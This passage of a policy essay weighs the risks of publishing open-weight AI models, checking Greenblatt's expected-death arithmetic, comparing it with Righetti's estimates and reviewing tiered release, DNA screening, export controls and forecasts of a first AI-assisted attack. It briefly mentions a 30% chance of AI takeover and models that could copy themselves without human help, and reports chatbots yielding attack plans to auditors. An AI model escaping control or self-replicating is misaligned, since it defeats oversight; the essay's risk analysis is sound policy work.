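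Amodei wants testing to settle such questions. Testing can show what a modified model is able to do, as OpenAI's work on gpt-oss did, but not how many people would attempt an attack or how soon a vaccine would be ready. Amodei also doesn't explain what should happen to an open-weight model that does badly in testing. If its developer may not publish it, then mandatory testing bans some open-weight models. An article in Tech Policy Press takes a similar position, calling a ban a terrible idea but arguing that open models should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk.

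The two sides therefore disagree more about when to act than about bans. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants evidence before release. The signatories' rule works well for common harms such as fraud, but protections against an epidemic could come too late.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated the effect of publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that publication would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only closed models had this ability and their safeguards worked well. Most of those expected deaths came from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19.

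His explanation does not quite support that number. He wrote that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and that publication would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An added 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. An estimate of 100,000 would require an added chance of about 0.33%, which is probably more than he meant by "somewhat more".

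The estimate could be consistent if some pandemics were much worse than COVID-19. For example, a further 0.02% yearly chance of an event that killed 350 million people would account for the missing 70,000 deaths. Greenblatt wrote that the harm has a heavy-tailed distribution, but he did not show this calculation. One reader asked how he had arrived at 0.1% and thought it too low.

Greenblatt valued the lost lives at $1 million to $10 million each, so the expected damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To match that, open weights would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% to the world's output compared with offering the same models as a closed service, and he doubted that their ordinary benefits were that large. Özcan and colleagues cite a study that expects open-source software to contribute about 2.2% of national output in the long run. But that figure covers all open-source software,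 and they acknowledge that evidence about open-weight AI is limited. The benefit of publishing only the most dangerous models is probably much smaller.

He nevertheless judged that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm, because he was more worried about AI systems escaping human control. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 30%, and the expected death toll from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Outside researchers can retrain an open-weight model and study its internal workings, which may help them learn how to keep later systems under control. Publication may also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

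With eight billion people alive, 20% is 1.6 billion expected deaths. The harm Greenblatt estimated would come to one million deaths over ten years, so publication would need to reduce the larger risk by only one part in 1,600 to prevent as many expected deaths as it caused. But if publication increased the larger risk by the same fraction, for example by helping more people build powerful AI, the expected deaths it caused would double to two million. Greenblatt acknowledged that such effects exist. His conclusion depends on the direction of a small effect that nobody can measure.

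It also depends heavily on his pessimism about AI. For someone who thinks this larger danger is thirty times smaller than he does, publication would have to reduce it by about 2% for its benefit to equal its harm, which is a lot to expect from outside researchers with downloaded models.

Another reader questioned whether those researchers need the most capable models. This reader observed that safety researchers had barely used the full versions of DeepSeek's models and mostly worked with much smaller ones, which developers could publish with less danger. Greenblatt replied that some researchers already used fairly large models and that more would as their tools improved, but he agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain. He had also written that the case for open weights would weaken if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

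Greenblatt declined to advocate publication because it would cause many deaths for an uncertain benefit. He thought a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. But he advised people who shared his worries about AI takeover not to campaign against such releases. He expected his view to change for more capable models, such as those that could speed up AI research by half or survive and copy themselves without human help, so developers can't cite his conclusion for models that capable.

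### Terrorists who do not maximise damage

Other readers objected that few terrorists try to do as much damage as possible. One of them pointed to a contest in which Bruce Schneier asked people to imagine cheap and devastating attacks. Many of the entries needed no biology, yet terrorists had not carried out attacks of that kind. Greenblatt agreed that this lowered the risk substantially, but he was not confident that the number of slightly competent attempts would stay at zero. A well-publicised early attack might also inspire others, as mass shootings have.

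The objection affects the size of his estimate more than its logic. If a tenth as many people would try, expected deaths fall from 100,000 to 10,000. That is still a large number, but at his lower value per life the damage would be $10 billion a year, which ordinary economic benefits might outweigh.

Evidence about how terrorists use AI partly supports the objection. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will adopt AI opportunistically, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, in Homeland Security News Wire, describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group. They said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to improve its conventional weapons, tactics and secrecy. The group adopted AI quickly but used it for the kind of violence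 it already practised. This is a reason to expect deadlier ordinary attacks, but it is weak evidence about the rare person who wants to cause a pandemic.

### Comparison with Righetti

Righetti's AI scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, about an eighth of Greenblatt's figure.

| | Greenblatt | Righetti |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers counted | Anyone, including organised groups | One to five people acting without direction |
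| Comparison | Open weights against well-guarded closed models | AI without safeguards against the baseline |
| Added chance of an epidemic each year | About 0.33%, if each kills 30 million | 0.9 percentage points |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 30 million | 2.5 million |
| Added expected deaths a year | 100,000 | 12,000 |

Righetti thinks an additional epidemic is almost three times as likely as Greenblatt's figures imply, but expects it to kill a twelfth as many people. Multiplying his two figures gives 22,500 deaths. His published total is lower because he compares medians, while the averages implied by his ranges differ by about 50,000. Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 is an expected value, so it is fairer to compare it with Righetti's 50,000, which removes most of the apparent disagreement.

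This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because both men had to guess how many people would attempt an attack. They may also have assumed different levels of help. Righetti specified that AI would raise graduates' success rate by ten percentage points, while Greenblatt's "significantly help" could mean more or less than that. Greenblatt's comparison also assumes that closed models are well guarded. If their safeguards are poor, attackers can already get much of the help from a closed service, and publishing weights adds fewer deaths than he estimated.

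### Release in tiers

Several proposals fall between a ban and unrestricted publication. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish most models, but to offer those above a danger threshold only to researchers with verified credentials, much as medical databases share patients' records. Researchers could also experiment with a model inside a controlled environment without receiving the weights. This is safer, because a single approved person can leak weights they have downloaded, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

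In November 2026 Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a more detailed scheme, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It sorts models into three zones. Developers publish the weights of green models, restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and suspend the release of red ones. An open-weight model enters a more dangerous zone at a lower level of ability than a closed model would, because its developer cannot rely on filters or account bans after release. The framework also requires developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into.

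A leading Chinese publisher of weights helped to write these rules, which is encouraging, but they are voluntary. Suppose ten developers in several countries have equally dangerous models, and each independently has a 20% chance of deciding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 89%, and attackers need only one. Özcan and colleagues give a real example from 2025, when Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it might be useful for weapons, while DeepSeek published an open-weight model that scored higher on general tests. Tiers protect people from the most dangerous models only if nearly every developer that could build one adopts similar thresholds.

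### Delay behind the closed frontier

Developers could also agree to publish a model only after closed models of similar ability have been in use for some time. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies the risks of open weights, says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that open models already lag closed ones by about six months. During that delay, software companies can use the closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers can run an equivalent without safeguards. A six-month delay helps much less against a new virus, given Amodei's estimate that a defence would take years.

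At Greenblatt's rate, delaying publication by another six months would avoid about 50,000 expected deaths even if nobody used the time to prepare. When many developers publish, however, attackers wait only as long as the least patient one does. If five developers wait a year and a sixth waits four months, attackers have weights after four months. One developer's restraint therefore has little effect on safety, and that developer may lose customers by waiting.

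### DNA synthesis screening

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous microbe and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, asked Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to run these checks, according to TechYes. Greenblatt also thought that developers of dangerous open-weight models should publicly support this measure.

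Screening works equally well whether one developer publishes a model or fifty do, because it acts later, when an attacker needs materials. In Righetti's model, it would lower the share of capable people who get past the practical obstacles. If it stopped half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, it would halve Greenblatt's figure to 50,000. It would also protect against attackers who use closed models or no AI.

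Screening also requires countries to cooperate, because a seller that doesn't screen can undermine the ones that do. Governments would need to agree on common rules for sellers. That is probably easier than agreeing on rules for AI, since screening is a small burden on legitimate customers and takes no useful model away from anyone. It doesn't protect against hacking, and it can't be the only defence against biological attacks.

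### Export controls

Export controls can apply to chips, to access to a closed model, or to the weights themselves. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order worked because the models were closed. If Anthropic had published the weights a month earlier, anyone who had downloaded them could have kept using the models.

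A control on future American weights would require American developers to check who was downloading them, so they could no longer publish openly. Just Security objected that this would destroy the main benefit of open models and do little about misuse within the United States. Foreign attackers could still use models from China or France, so the control would reduce danger only while American open-weight models were clearly more capable than foreign ones.

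Controls on chips, by contrast, limit how many developers can train a dangerous model. Amodei prefers them partly for this reason. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that the controls appear to have reduced Chinese companies' computing power but did not stop DeepSeek from developing competitive open-weight models. Better methods let developers do more with fewer chips, and distillation lets them learn from models that others trained. A later Just Security article concludes that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when innovation spreads worldwide through open weights.

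### Predictions about a first major attack

Estimates like Greenblatt's are hard to check because the events are rare. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues imagine that a smaller disaster has already happened and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments led to it. They end with nine falsifiable predictions about a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack.

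Casper told the Harvard Gazette that he expects the attackers in a major event to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. A major event here is a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He thinks a developer that uses every available protection can make a closed model very secure, but not perfectly secure, against consistent misuse.

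A major attack with the help of a well-guarded closed model would count against that prediction. Some evidence already suggests that closed models are less secure against requests about conventional attacks. The Homeland Security News Wire article reports that the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The prediction may also be hard to check, because a model on a private computer leaves no record with its developer. Even with the intruder's complete log, Hugging Face could not tell which model had produced it until OpenAI came forward.

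He told the Gazette that something will eventually happen, which no period without an incident could disprove. His statement that there were credible risks within months, or a year or two, is easier to test. But if the yearly chance of a major event were 30%, two years would still pass without one about half the time, so if none occurred in 2027 and 2028, that would be weak evidence against him.

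Casper said an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. People can check this forecast sooner than the ones about attacks, and CAISI or AISI could test it with the comparisons they already make. If open models took two years to catch up instead, defenders would have much longer to fix software, and delaying publication would look more practical.

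A first attack could also come from outside the three fields. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urged AI companies to take conventional threats about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and warned that a major AI-assisted attack could lead to hasty regulation, including limits on distributing models. A bombing planned with a chatbot could kill more than 50 people without testing Casper and Kamachee's predictions about cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

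Even a biological attack that met their definition could be 200 times smaller than the epidemics in Righetti's model, which kill more than 10,000 people. Such an attack would be strong evidence that someone was willing and able to attack with AI's help, and Righetti's estimates of how many people try might have to rise. It would provide much less evidence about whether the same person could have started a pandemic.
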